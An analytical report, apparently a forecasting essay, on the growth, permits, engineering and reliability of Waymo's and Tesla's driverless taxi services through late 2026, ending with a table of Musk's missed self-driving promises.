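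One fix does not necessarily resolve a whole category of failure. The April incidents involved ramp signs and the May ones involved cones. Waymo changed the software for both, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. The first of these incidents was on 11 April, and nearly eight months later Waymo still has no permanent remedy. A forecast for a service that covers every kind of road should allow for several delays like this one, though some could overlap.

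Tesla has an advantage in finding many of these faults while there is still a person in the car to correct them, because its owners already use FSD near school buses and roadworks across most of the country. But when a power cut turns off the traffic lights, a Tesla owner drives through the junction without remote help, so no backlog of requests builds up. Tesla's billions of supervised miles therefore include no example of the failure that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

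## Evidence from the growth of driverless service

A company knows more about its cars' failures than it publishes, so its decisions are evidence too. Removing the human from a car saves the company a wage, but it must then pay for any crash that person would have prevented.

Suppose a safety monitor costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 miles per hour, so the monitor costs $2 a mile. If a serious crash costs the company $10 million in compensation and lost business, removing the monitor saves money only if the monitor would prevent fewer than one such crash per 5 million miles. For a scrape that costs $20,000, the break-even rate is one per 10,000 miles. So a company that removes monitors to save money probably believes its cars rarely hurt anyone badly, but it may still expect frequent minor scrapes.

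It can also be wrong. California fully approved taxi services from both Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco in August 2023, but Cruise stopped operating later that year, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. Wages are also not the only motive. Musk's pay package includes a target of a million working robotaxis, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The size of the fleet matters because a dozen driverless cars can impress investors at little risk, while running 4,000 is a much more expensive bet.

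### Waymo's rides, cars and territory

Waymo announces round numbers of paid rides per week. The car counts below come from the nearest available month.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Cars | Metropolitan areas | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | – | – | – |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | – | 3 | 5 months |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | – | 3 | 3 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 1,500 | 4 | 6 months |
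| December 2025 | 450,000 | 3,000 | 5 | 9 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | Over 3,000 | 10 | 20 months |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 | About 4,000 | 14 | Unknown |

The starting date is uncertain. Manifold's *How many paid Waymo rides per week at the end of 2025?*, a prediction market question, dates the 10,000 rides to May 2023, while Lee's (2024) *Waymo is growing exponentially* dates them to August. The December 2025 figure comes from an investor's letter cited in eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates*, and the last row comes from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Outlets count 13 to 15 areas, partly because some treat San José separately from San Francisco.

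The number of areas exaggerates Waymo's growth because the new ones are small. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces Bloomberg's breakdown from September 2026:

| Area | Cars | Square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 330 |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 |
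| Miami | Over 200 | 100 |
| Each of eight others | Dozens to just over 100 | 50 to just over 60 |

The nine areas that opened in 2026 had less than a fifth of the cars. Together the 14 areas covered about 1,600 square miles, and in October Waymo began adding nearly 250 more, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

Waymo now drives about 50 million rider-only miles a quarter in the five areas its safety releases cover. Excluding Atlanta, the total was 31 million in the summer quarter of 2025 and 44, 45 and 48 million in the next three quarters. Growth in the older cities therefore nearly stopped at the start of 2026.

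Waymo's service is weaker on freeways and in bad weather. It began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and has since twice withdrawn from freeways everywhere, as Sataua reports. Denver is its only city with regular heavy snow. The service there has a few dozen cars and opened to the public in September, so it has not yet run through a winter.

### The million rides that did not arrive

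Waymo grew from 10,000 to 250,000 rides a week in 23 months, which is 4.6 doublings, or one every five months. Two more doublings at that pace would have brought it to a million a week by February 2026, but in October it had reached about half that.

Many forecasters expected something similar. In January 2025, traders on Manifold's *How many paid Waymo rides per week at the end of 2026?* gave a 14% chance that Waymo would still be below a million paid rides a week at the end of 2026. Waymo aimed to reach a million by then, according to its *2025 year in review* (2025). The forecasting company FutureSearch's later central estimate for the fourth quarter was 750,000.

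The next doubling, from 250,000 to 500,000, took 11 months. Waymo has since repeated only the rounded figure of 500,000, but California's records allow a closer estimate. In September, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there with roughly 2,150 cars, or 24 rides per car per day. If its other cars, about 1,600 of them, were as busy, the national total was about 630,000. With a total between 500,000 and 630,000, the doubling time since April 2025 is between 13 and 18 months.

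The projection failed partly because it used average growth over 23 months, during which growth had already begun to slow. The doubling time was three months in the summer of 2024 and six months by April 2025. Later growth was closer to linear. Waymo added 400,000 weekly rides in the 19 months to March 2026, or about 21,000 a month. At that pace, it would reach a million weekly rides in early 2028.

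Some of the early growth also came from one-time changes, such as dropping a city's waiting list. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* found that Waymo's California trips grew by an average of 15% a month from August 2023 to December 2025, which also means they doubled every five months. Growth peaked at 50% in mid-2024, when Waymo expanded into Los Angeles and dropped its San Francisco waiting list.

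Growth in California is now much slower. Hubbard reports a record 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, up 50% on a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. The months before the record were poor:

| Period in 2026 | California rides a week |
|---|---|
| April | 330,000 |
| June | 315,000 |
| July and August | 288,000 |
| September | 357,000 |

A few months of slow growth may not indicate a lasting slowdown. California rides grew by only about 2% in both January and February 2025, then by 27% in March, according to Magzter's *It's Waymo's World. We're All Just Riding in It*. But the present slowdown has lasted more than a year, and it began well before the first freeway withdrawal in May 2026.

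### Tesla's slow start and fast autumn

Tesla's Austin service began with only 10 to 12 cars, but two months later, in August 2025, its zone covered about 170 square miles compared with Waymo's 90, according to Particle's *Waymo Fleet Jumps in California as Tesla Extends Austin Robotaxi Service*. The comparison meant little, because a company can easily enlarge a zone while a monitor is there to catch mistakes.

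Unsupervised miles came much later. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports a total of 380,000 miles in late July 2026 and over a million by 3 September. By the end of September, the total was nearly 2 million. It was doubling about every four weeks.

On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes that it did not say whether these included supervised driving. If the unsupervised total had kept doubling every four weeks for two more months, it would have reached almost exactly 10 million. That would have required about 127,000 miles a day, or nearly 100 for each of the 1,300 or so cars that the crowd-sourced site Robotaxi Tracker now counts. Waymo's cars average about 150, so this is possible, though Tesla had fewer cars in October. Whether the miles were unsupervised matters because Tesla needs roughly 9 million unsupervised miles for a useful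 comparison with Waymo's injury crash rate.

Tesla's fleet is just as hard to measure. Robotaxi Tracker's count would make it about a third the size of Waymo's, up from a twentieth in September, but that count appears to include the Bay Area cars, which still have safety drivers. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) found that riders had logged only 518 of the Cybercabs on the state's list by 26 November. Tesla had added 285 of them to the list that day. Registered cars may not be carrying passengers, and riders don't log every car that is.

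Tesla's zones cover only small parts of its six metropolitan areas, but at least one is larger than Waymo's zone in the same city. According to Lambert, Tesla's Houston zone covered about 250 square miles in October, five times the area Waymo covered there in September. When a large zone has few cars, the main effect is that riders wait a long time.

### Cars, depots and customers

Waymo has to buy cars and fit them with its sensors. It took its last delivery from Jaguar in early 2025, according to a company statement quoted on Manifold's *How many Waymo rides per week at end of 2026?*. The replacement, a Chinese-made car called the Ojai, carried its first paying passengers in July 2026. Fleet growth slowed in between. Judging by Waymo's recalls, the fleet doubled in the six months to November 2025 but grew by less than 50% in the following year.

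Money was probably not the obstacle, since investors gave Waymo $16 billion in February 2026 (Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*). But each car's revenue has to cover the car, its sensors, electricity, cleaning, repairs and staff. Sacra estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue that month was $355 million, or about $118,000 per car.

The cars also need depots that are close to customers and have enough chargers. CNBC's *Waymo reports 250,000 paid robotaxi rides per week in U.S* mentions that Waymo uses outside firms to look after part of its fleet. The cars drive empty miles when they go to a depot, wait for a request or go to pick up a rider.

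In August 2023, 64% of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger. That share fell to about 44% by late 2025, close to the 40% or more that earlier research found for services such as Uber. It was 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026 and rose to 47.9% in the third, when Waymo drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, cars may have been preparing for new territory, or Waymo may have positioned them badly while freeway service was returning. Under any of these explanations, a shortage of cars did not limit rides that summer.

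Remote staff don't seem to be limiting growth either. Waymo reported that remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in California that quarter, or one every 206 miles. At that rate, the national fleet would have about 20,000 such stops a week, fewer than two an hour for each of the roughly 70 people on duty in February, although these stops may be only a small part of their work. The rate per mile didn't change from the previous quarter, so Waymo would need more staff as it grew unless each stop took less time.

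Demand is harder to judge from outside the company. In June 2026, Waymo began inviting frequent riders in three cities to pay $29.99 a month for priority matching, free cancellations and a 10% credit (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Priority matching is worth paying for only if cars are sometimes scarce, but a company with too many customers would have little reason to offer loyalty credits. Waymo could be short of cars at some hours and have spare cars at others.

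### Permits and city councils

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may operate. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) must then approve a passenger safety plan before a company can charge for driverless rides there. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), a CPUC decision, gives the dates of Waymo's expansions.

| DMV approval | CPUC approval | Gap |
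|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | March 2024 | 7 weeks |
| March 2025 | May 2025 | 9 weeks |
| November 2025 | August 2026 | 38 weeks |

Waymo caused part of the last delay by taking 68 days to file its plan, compared with eight or nine days on earlier occasions. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked for more information about unaccompanied children and about protecting riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had already objected that stalled Waymos could block its trolleys, citing the San Francisco power cut. The staff dismissed that objection as outside the decision's scope, but they raised a similar concern when they asked about disruptions, so Waymo's earlier operating failure in San Francisco may have slowed the permit.

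While Waymo waited for the permit, it could not expand into parts of the state or charge Californians for rides in its Ojai vehicle (Ars Technica, *Free Waymo rides in California?*, 2026). It opened in San Diego 18 days after the approval, which strongly suggests that the wait had delayed its launch there.

Elsewhere, the problem may be that there are no rules under which to apply. Washington's city council split 3–3 in November over permits for driverless testing, which stalled Waymo's planned launch (Faisal 2026, *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum*). Waymo had said in February that it was laying the groundwork for service in more than 20 additional cities in 2026, and by December it had opened in eight of them.

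### Why Tesla has not sought California's permit

Tesla carries passengers in the Bay Area under a charter permit, the kind a limousine company holds. A CPUC official said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Tesla has given no clear public reason for not applying to run one.

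Lambert's explanation that Tesla wants to avoid handing over data is plausible. Driverless services have to file quarterly reports, and outsiders use Waymo's to calculate its empty miles, collisions and calls for remote help. A charter service does not file these reports. To run a driverless service, Tesla would also have to convince the DMV that its cars did not pose an unreasonable risk, and perhaps wait months to add each new area.

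But if its software is ready, Tesla is giving up a large market by staying out of California, which provides more than half of Waymo's rides. For now, Tesla can put as many cars as it trusts into Texas and Florida, where the rules are lighter, so its absence from California is only mild evidence that it doubts it would pass. That evidence will become stronger if Tesla fills those markets and still does not apply.

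### Cars without steering wheels

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal equipment standards, some of which assume that a car has manual controls. A maker whose vehicle can't comply needs an exemption from NHTSA. Zoox received an exemption in July 2026 that limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year.

Tesla avoided that limit by certifying the Cybercab itself. If NHTSA's inquiry went against the certification and Tesla needed a similar exemption, the 1,107 cars already registered in Texas would equal 44% of a year's allowance.

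The Cybercab operates only in Austin and Dallas so far, with Miami due on 10 December. Building it is a stronger sign of confidence than removing monitors from Model Ys, because Tesla can quickly put a safety driver back in a Model Y but not in a production Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Sales to the public would be much weaker evidence. Tesla may deliver some Cybercabs to private buyers by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that the buyers would not be able to use them.

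### What slow growth can tell us

Lee argued in 2024 that Waymo's difficulties were increasingly economic and logistical rather than technical. A Waymo manager told Fortune (2024) that the company was expanding slowly on purpose because it was "bad business to overrun supply". Each explanation for slow growth should produce a different pattern in the evidence.

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
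| Poor reliability | Service shrinks after incidents, often in every city at once; calls for remote help per mile stay high |
| Caution | Growth is slow despite spare cars, permits and a clean record |
| Too few cars or depots | Waits are long, cars are busy and empty miles fall |
| Weak demand | Waits are short, discounts appear and empty miles rise |
| Permits | Growth is slow in particular places and jumps after approval |

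Lee's view fits 2025 well. Waymo was growing about as fast as it could add cars. Between spring and the end of the year, its fleet doubled and its rides rose by 80%, with each car still giving more than 20 rides a day.

It does not fit 2026 as well. In California, Waymo added cars while rides fell and empty miles rose, and its withdrawal from freeways affected every market at once. Reliability was clearly part of the problem. But even if the freeway withdrawal explains the whole difference between the summer and September, it reduced Waymo's California rides by about a fifth, which is too little to explain why the national total was only about half the projection. Permits, the change of vehicle, the small size of the new services and demand probably account for much of the rest. California's figures for the last quarter of 2026 will provide another test, because Waymo has been off the freeways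 again since November.

Tesla's first year is easier to interpret, because neither supply nor permits can explain why it had driven only 380,000 unsupervised miles after 13 months. It builds well over a million cars a year, and Texas did not make it wait for permits like California's. Tesla must have lacked confidence in its software or been unusually cautious. The difference matters little for a forecast, since in both cases Tesla had not yet seen enough in its own data to take the risk.

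The rapid growth of Tesla's driverless service since July suggests the company has become either more confident or more willing to take risks. Federal crash reports could help show which. Tesla reported 24 driverless crashes in its first 2 million unsupervised miles. If it has really driven another 8 million since September and the crash rate has not changed, the reports for October and November should contain about 96 more. A much lower number would mean the cars had improved or many of those miles were driven with a person aboard.

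## Evidence from engineering: sensors, data and models

Whether the cars keep improving depends on what limits them now and whether more data, more computation or different sensors can overcome those limits. Since late 2025, Waymo and Tesla have both described their systems in some detail, mostly in blog posts and conference talks that were also advertisements.

### From sensors to steering

A driving system has to work out what is around the car (perception), predict what other road users will do (prediction) and choose a path (planning). It also needs a way to check the result. Engineers used to write a separate program for each step. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) explains why Tesla abandoned that approach. A hand-designed boundary between perception and planning loses information, such as the degree of uncertainty about an object. Engineers also struggle to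 write human preferences as rules. In Elluswamy's example, a car meets a large puddle on a two-way road. Driving around it through the oncoming lane is sensible if the road ahead is visibly clear, but a rule against entering oncoming lanes and a rule against driving through puddles don't determine which one the car should break.

Tesla therefore trains a single "end-to-end" network that turns raw video from the car's cameras, along with its speed, audio and navigation instructions, into the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input amounts to about two billion tokens (small chunks of data), which the network must reduce to two. The network can easily learn a coincidence instead of a cause, for example that cars brake when branches shake. Tesla also trains it to report objects, traffic lights and the shape of the scene, and to explain its choices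 in words. Engineers use these reports to diagnose errors, though the car doesn't need them to drive.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with two learned parts feeding a third. A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data to detect objects and extract other features. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can suggest turning around when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. The third part, a decoder, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path.

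| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps made in advance, used as one more input | Ordinary navigation maps |
| Perception | Encoder lists objects and passes on learned features | Inside the single network |
| Prediction and planning | Decoder forecasts other road users and proposes paths | Same network gives steering and acceleration |
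| Checking in the car | Separate software tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws | Two chips run copies of the network and cross-check |

Elluswamy (2026) said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a June talk, that every other self-driving company seemed to use separate modules. This is only partly true of Waymo, whose modules exchange learned features and are trained together, so errors in the final path can be used to correct the perception stage too.

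The difference in how the two systems check for errors matters more. Tesla's two chips have separate power supplies and sensor feeds, so one can drive if the other breaks. But two copies of a network will tend to misread the same scene in the same way. Waymo's checker is different software from the system it checks, so it has a better chance of spotting a bad path, although it didn't stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses or driving into closed lanes.

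### What more computation buys

The best evidence that driving software improves predictably comes from Waymo's researchers. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether errors fall along a smooth curve as training grows, a pattern that language-model developers rely on.

The study used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, to train 84 models. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Each model received a summary of the road layout, the traffic lights and the last five seconds of movement, not raw video, and had to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users. The study used seven amounts of computing, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest.

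The error in predicting what people did fell with computing power C as

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is an error that remains however much computing power the company adds. For the best results, a tenfold larger budget called for a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as much data.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee better driving. Elluswamy warned in 2025 that a model's plans can closely match recorded human driving, yet the model can still drive poorly once its own actions change what happens next. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore tested their models in simulation, after a little extra training as planners. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the model chose an action every tenth of a second. A run failed if the car hit something or if the distance it travelled differed greatly from the human driver's. Failures fell steadily as training compute grew. Earlier studies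 had found little connection between how well models matched recorded driving and how well they drove in simulation, but those studies compared models of different designs, while Waymo's differed only in scale.

Failures may fall predictably but slowly as computing power grows. Suppose, for illustration, that they fall with the fifth root of computing power. Cutting them tenfold would then take 100,000 times the computing power and, if the measured proportions still held, about 160 times the data and a model 1,400 times as large. Such a model would probably have more than 10 billion parameters. A company could train it in a data center but would have trouble running it in a car.

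The curve also bent, and a formula with the constant L∞ fitted the results much better than one without it, just as Jones's reliability records needed a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limits of their study caused most of the bend, chiefly the size of the dataset, overlapping examples and the sparse summary of each scene. Even a real floor here wouldn't limit how safe the cars could become, because two good drivers often take the same junction differently, and a simulated car that gets well ahead of the recorded human counts as a failure whether or not it endangers anyone.

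### Practice on roads that don't exist

Rare faults show up slowly on the road, so it matters a lot whether engineers can find them in simulation. Both companies now use neural networks to generate video of made-up traffic scenes.

Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of general video. Waymo adapted the model to produce both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can ask in plain words for fog or nightfall, rearrange the other vehicles, or convert a dashcam clip into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

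In a February talk, Elluswamy showed that Tesla's simulator can generate about a minute of video from all eight camera views together. Tesla uses it to replay old failures. In one, a driver intervened because the car passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog. In the reconstructed scene, a newer version of the driving software gave them more room. Engineers can also change an uneventful highway drive so that the car in the next lane cuts in.

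Both companies can then train the software by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. Waymo also uses a network called the Critic to look for bad driving in simulation and on the road.

If simulation exposes rare faults before the fleet meets them, reliability could grow faster than Duane's power law predicts from road miles. But simulating a hazard is easier than teaching a car to handle it. In February 2026, Waymo's simulation showcase included a flooded suburban street. By late April, the company was tightening limits on the weather its cars could drive in because they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

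Engineers also can't use a simulator to find out how often a hazard occurs, which they can learn only from real traffic. If software mishandles 1% of cut-ins of a certain kind, and those cut-ins happen once every 100,000 miles, the failure occurs once every 10 million miles. If they happen once every 10,000 miles, the failure is ten times as common.

### Tesla's fleet and the 10-billion-mile mark

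Tesla relies mainly on its customers' driving to address the long tail of rare events. In February Elluswamy estimated that they drive about 500 years' worth of hours every day, which is 4.4 million hours, or ten times the dataset in Waymo's study. At an assumed 30 miles per hour, a Tesla somewhere in the fleet would encounter a once-in-100-million-miles event about every 18 hours, while Waymo's taxis, at 4 million miles a week, would encounter one about twice a year. Tesla's fleet would need 16 days to match the driving in the 160-fold larger dataset from the illustration above, and Waymo's taxis would need a little over four years.

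Most of those hours are useless for training, Elluswamy says, because people are driving on a highway with nothing happening. Tesla can't store all the data, so its cars run small programs that detect particular scenes, such as a school bus, or moments when events differ from what the software predicted. Events that set off none of these triggers are lost. Waymo's researchers also found that uneventful driving dominates their data. They suggest this is one reason that, for a given computing budget, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needs far more examples for its size.

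Musk has said that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data. FSD has since passed that total. Elluswamy cited more than 10 billion miles in June 2026, and the count was 14 billion in August.

Tesla's progress shows no visible threshold at 10 billion miles. The company began driverless rides in January, well before reaching that total, so a small service didn't need that many miles. By late July it had driven only 380,000 unsupervised miles. In October, when FSD had probably covered about 17 billion miles, Tesla was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Musk was wrong if he meant that owners could stop watching the road soon after the 10-billionth mile. If he meant only the order of magnitude, he could still be right at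 20 or 30 billion, but the figure would then be little help in predicting when unsupervised driving will reach customers' cars.

Tesla would be slow to close the gap with Waymo through mileage alone. A rough comparison of intervention data put its supervised software about nine times behind in mid-2026. Under the power law with a slope of 0.5, a ninefold gain takes 81 times the miles. Starting from 10 billion miles and adding a billion every 24 days, FSD's current pace, that would take more than 50 years. So if Tesla catches up within a few years, it will be mainly through better models and better selection of data.

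### The computer in the car

A larger network has to run on a computer that fits in the car, uses little power and responds within a fraction of a second. Waymo trains large "teacher" models in data centers, then uses a technique called distillation to train smaller "student" models that run in the car and keep much of the teachers' skill. Even so, Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that vision-language models are too slow to control the car directly, so they only supply hints.

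Tesla's difficulty is with the computers in cars it has already sold. In 2016 it told buyers that every new car had the hardware for full self-driving, and it later charged up to $15,000 for the software (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026 Elluswamy still said that all the company's vehicles had the necessary sensors and computing power. Two months later Musk said that cars with the older Hardware 3 (HW3) computer could not drive unsupervised, according to *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability* (Tesla North, 2026). He blamed memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data.

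IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) reports that HW3's effective bandwidth is about an eighth of that of its successor, AI4, though Tesla had designed for a third. On 3 December, Musk attributed the shortfall to another company's component inside the chip. The fault affects about 4 million cars. Tesla had advertised 68 gigabytes per second for HW3 and 224 for AI4, so an eighth of AI4's bandwidth would be 28 gigabytes per second.

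Bandwidth matters because the chip has to read the network's parameters from memory each time it processes a frame of video. If every parameter takes one byte and the chip handles 36 frames a second, the frame rate of Tesla's simulated video, then bandwidth caps the size of the network:

| Computer | Bandwidth | Most parameters it can read per frame |
|---|---|---|
| HW3 as advertised | 68 GB/s | 1.9 billion |
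| HW3 in practice | 28 GB/s | 0.8 billion |
| AI4 | 224 GB/s | 6.2 billion |

Engineers can work around these limits to some extent by processing fewer frames or storing parameters more compactly. But they can't get eight times as much out of HW3 without losing some capability, which is why its owners get a reduced version of FSD 14.

Owners who paid for FSD may get a discount on a new car, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026). In April Tesla had also talked of refitting older cars. But in July its next chip, AI5, was not yet in production, and Musk said the first chips would go to Tesla's humanoid robot. In October Tesla cut the memory planned for AI5 and AI6 to build more robots, though Musk expects the cut to have a negligible effect on performance (IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026)).

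AI4 could also prove inadequate for full self-driving, as HW3 did. Tesla plans a version with 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and Electrek (2026) takes this as a sign that Tesla's engineers already find the current chip limiting. The inference is reasonable but weak, since companies also improve chips that work well. Tesla's driverless taxis suggest that AI4 can handle slow routes in small zones, but it is unknown whether it can handle every road while the owner sleeps. The history of HW3 is a reason to discount Tesla's assurances.

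A taxi company can replace its computers as it replaces its cars. The limits of onboard computers therefore matter most for a private car that drives itself anywhere, and much less for Waymo's fleet or the Cybercab.

### Glare, darkness and fog

Cameras measure brightness and colour, and the software has to infer distance from the picture. Lidar measures distance directly by timing its own laser pulses, so darkness doesn't affect it. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog, rain and dust much better than light does, and it also measures speed. Neither lidar nor radar can detect whether a traffic light is red. Waymo's August post calls the combination of all three "indispensable", although it gives no figures for what each sensor contributes.

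The argument for using only cameras usually starts from the fact that people drive with their eyes. This shows that vision can be enough for human-level driving if the software interprets it as well as a brain does, but it is weak evidence that cameras alone can reach a tenth of the human crash rate, because people also crash when they can't see.

The statistical case for extra sensors is that two imperfect ones rarely fail together. If cameras miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters and lidar misses one in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss once in 10 million. But if just 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats lidar, such as a thick layer of road dirt, the joint rate rises to about one in a million. In this example, adding lidar is still well worth it, but it reduces misses about 90-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

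Experiments have produced mixed results on whether adding lidar to cameras improves driving. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of a driving network in the CARLA simulator, one with a camera and lidar and one with only a camera. The lidar version scored about 61 out of 100 and the camera-only version about 45, mainly because the lidar version completed more of its routes. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) tested the same two designs on recordings of real traffic, and both scored 84, though that test covers only the next few seconds of driving. Both studies used small research models far less capable than Waymo's or Tesla's, and neither came close to measuring failures that happen once in a million miles.

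Tesla's road record is more worrying. NHTSA's investigation of crashes in glare, fog and dust covers nine cases, one of them fatal. Elluswamy's June talk included a clip from China of FSD driving in dense fog, with the comment "No problem." Together, the clip and the crashes show that FSD can sometimes, but not always, drive in poor visibility, but they don't show how often it fails.

Better sensors would also not fix many of the known failures. Waymo's cars had lidar and radar when they drove between the cones in May, and the remote agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin had to interpret the scene, not measure a distance. Teslas that run red lights would still run them with lidar. Lidar probably lowers the minimum crash rate Waymo can reach in poor visibility, but many of the long-tail failures that now trouble both companies come from misunderstanding the scene, and model quality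 matters more for those.

### Waymo's "false summit"

In the last of its ten lessons, Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver is a "false summit", a peak with a higher one hidden behind it. It says only a purpose-built system, hardened by driving with no human in the car, can mature safely. Waymo doesn't mention Tesla, but *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) is surely right that Tesla is the target.

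The claim about driverless experience is well founded, because when a Tesla owner takes over, the recording shows what the person did next but not whether the software would have recovered. People also deal with problems without noticing that they are doing so, as when a power cut turns off the traffic lights.

The claim that the system must be purpose-built is weaker. Waymo says that it relied heavily on manual driving data for years, and its scaling study used only such data. Tesla has also carried passengers with nobody at the wheel, using software that grew out of driver assistance. This rules out the strongest version of the claim, that a driver-assistance system can never become a driverless one. It doesn't show that Tesla's approach can reach Waymo's level of safety, but Tesla is now gathering the kind of experience that Waymo says Tesla lacks, from its own driverless taxis.

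Waymo has a related worry about relying on a single end-to-end network. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car has no refresh button. This supports Waymo's use of a separate checker more than its use of lidar.

Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons*, written in October 2024, makes the best case for Tesla. Waymo was then far ahead, but its cars reportedly cost $200,000 each, while Musk was promising a Cybercab for under $30,000. Cheaper cars can be deployed more widely and collect more data. The essay also draws on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that in AI research, general methods given more computation have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge. If the same holds for driving, Waymo's mix of learned models and human-designed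 structure might work better for some years but eventually lose to Tesla's approach.

The lesson applies less to Waymo now than it did in 2024, because learned models have replaced much of that structure. It also doesn't apply to lidar, which gives a general method more data to learn from. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page calls advanced AI for vision and planning, run on efficient hardware, the only way to a general solution, but Tesla has published nothing showing that extra sensors would hinder this approach.

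The cost argument is stronger, but it depends on who owns the car. If a Waymo costs $100,000 more than a Tesla and lasts 300,000 miles, the difference is 33 cents a mile. A taxi service could afford that to have fewer crashes, at least until a rival matched its safety, but few families would pay an extra $100,000 for a car. Tesla's design is therefore easier to scale if its software becomes safe enough, though Waymo's makes that level of safety easier to reach.

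### How alike the designs have become

Waymo's and Tesla's software has become much more alike. Waymo has replaced many specialised programs with a few large models that are trained together. Tesla's single network now also outputs information about objects and traffic lights, which separate modules used to pass along. Both companies search their fleets for rare events, replay them in learned simulators and use reinforcement learning to improve the result. A good idea at one company can therefore help the other, which would no longer need a different kind of system to use it.

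Both companies have reduced their sensor hardware. Waymo's sixth-generation system still uses all three sensor types, but it has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five, with six radars as before. Tesla went from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021 and has not gone back. It has, however, copied Waymo's use of limited service zones and remote staff. Those help a taxi whose software gets stuck, but they can't help it see a pedestrian in low sun.

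Waymo is better placed than Tesla to find out whether lidar is still necessary. It can run its models without the lidar data on millions of miles of recorded driving and count the extra errors. Tesla can't run the reverse test on its customers' cars, because they have no lidar. If Waymo dropped lidar from a future taxi, that would be strong evidence that Tesla had been right to rely on cameras. So far, Waymo has reduced the number of lidars on each taxi from five to four.

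## Forecasts, bets and how they have turned out

For more than ten years, people have been predicting when self-driving cars will arrive, and many of the predicted dates have passed. That record helps show how much to discount the next promise.

### Musk's dates

Almost every year since 2016, Musk has said when a Tesla will drive with nobody watching. This table gives one such promise from most years.

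| Said | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | "Complete autonomy" in less than two years | June 2018 | Missed |
| May 2017 | Owners can sleep at the wheel in about two years | May 2019 | Missed |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution | End of 2019 | Missed |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 | End of 2020 | Missed |
| January 2021 | The car drives itself more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | Missed |
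| April 2022 | Cameras and neural networks drive as well as humans | End of 2022 | Missed |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving at Level 4 or 5 | End of 2023 | Missed |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas and California | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2025 | Owners can sleep in their cars in many US cities | End of 2025 | Missed |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in owners' cars, inside Robotaxi zones | June 2027 | Open |
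| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | Open |

(Elluswamy, not Musk, gave the October 2026 date.)

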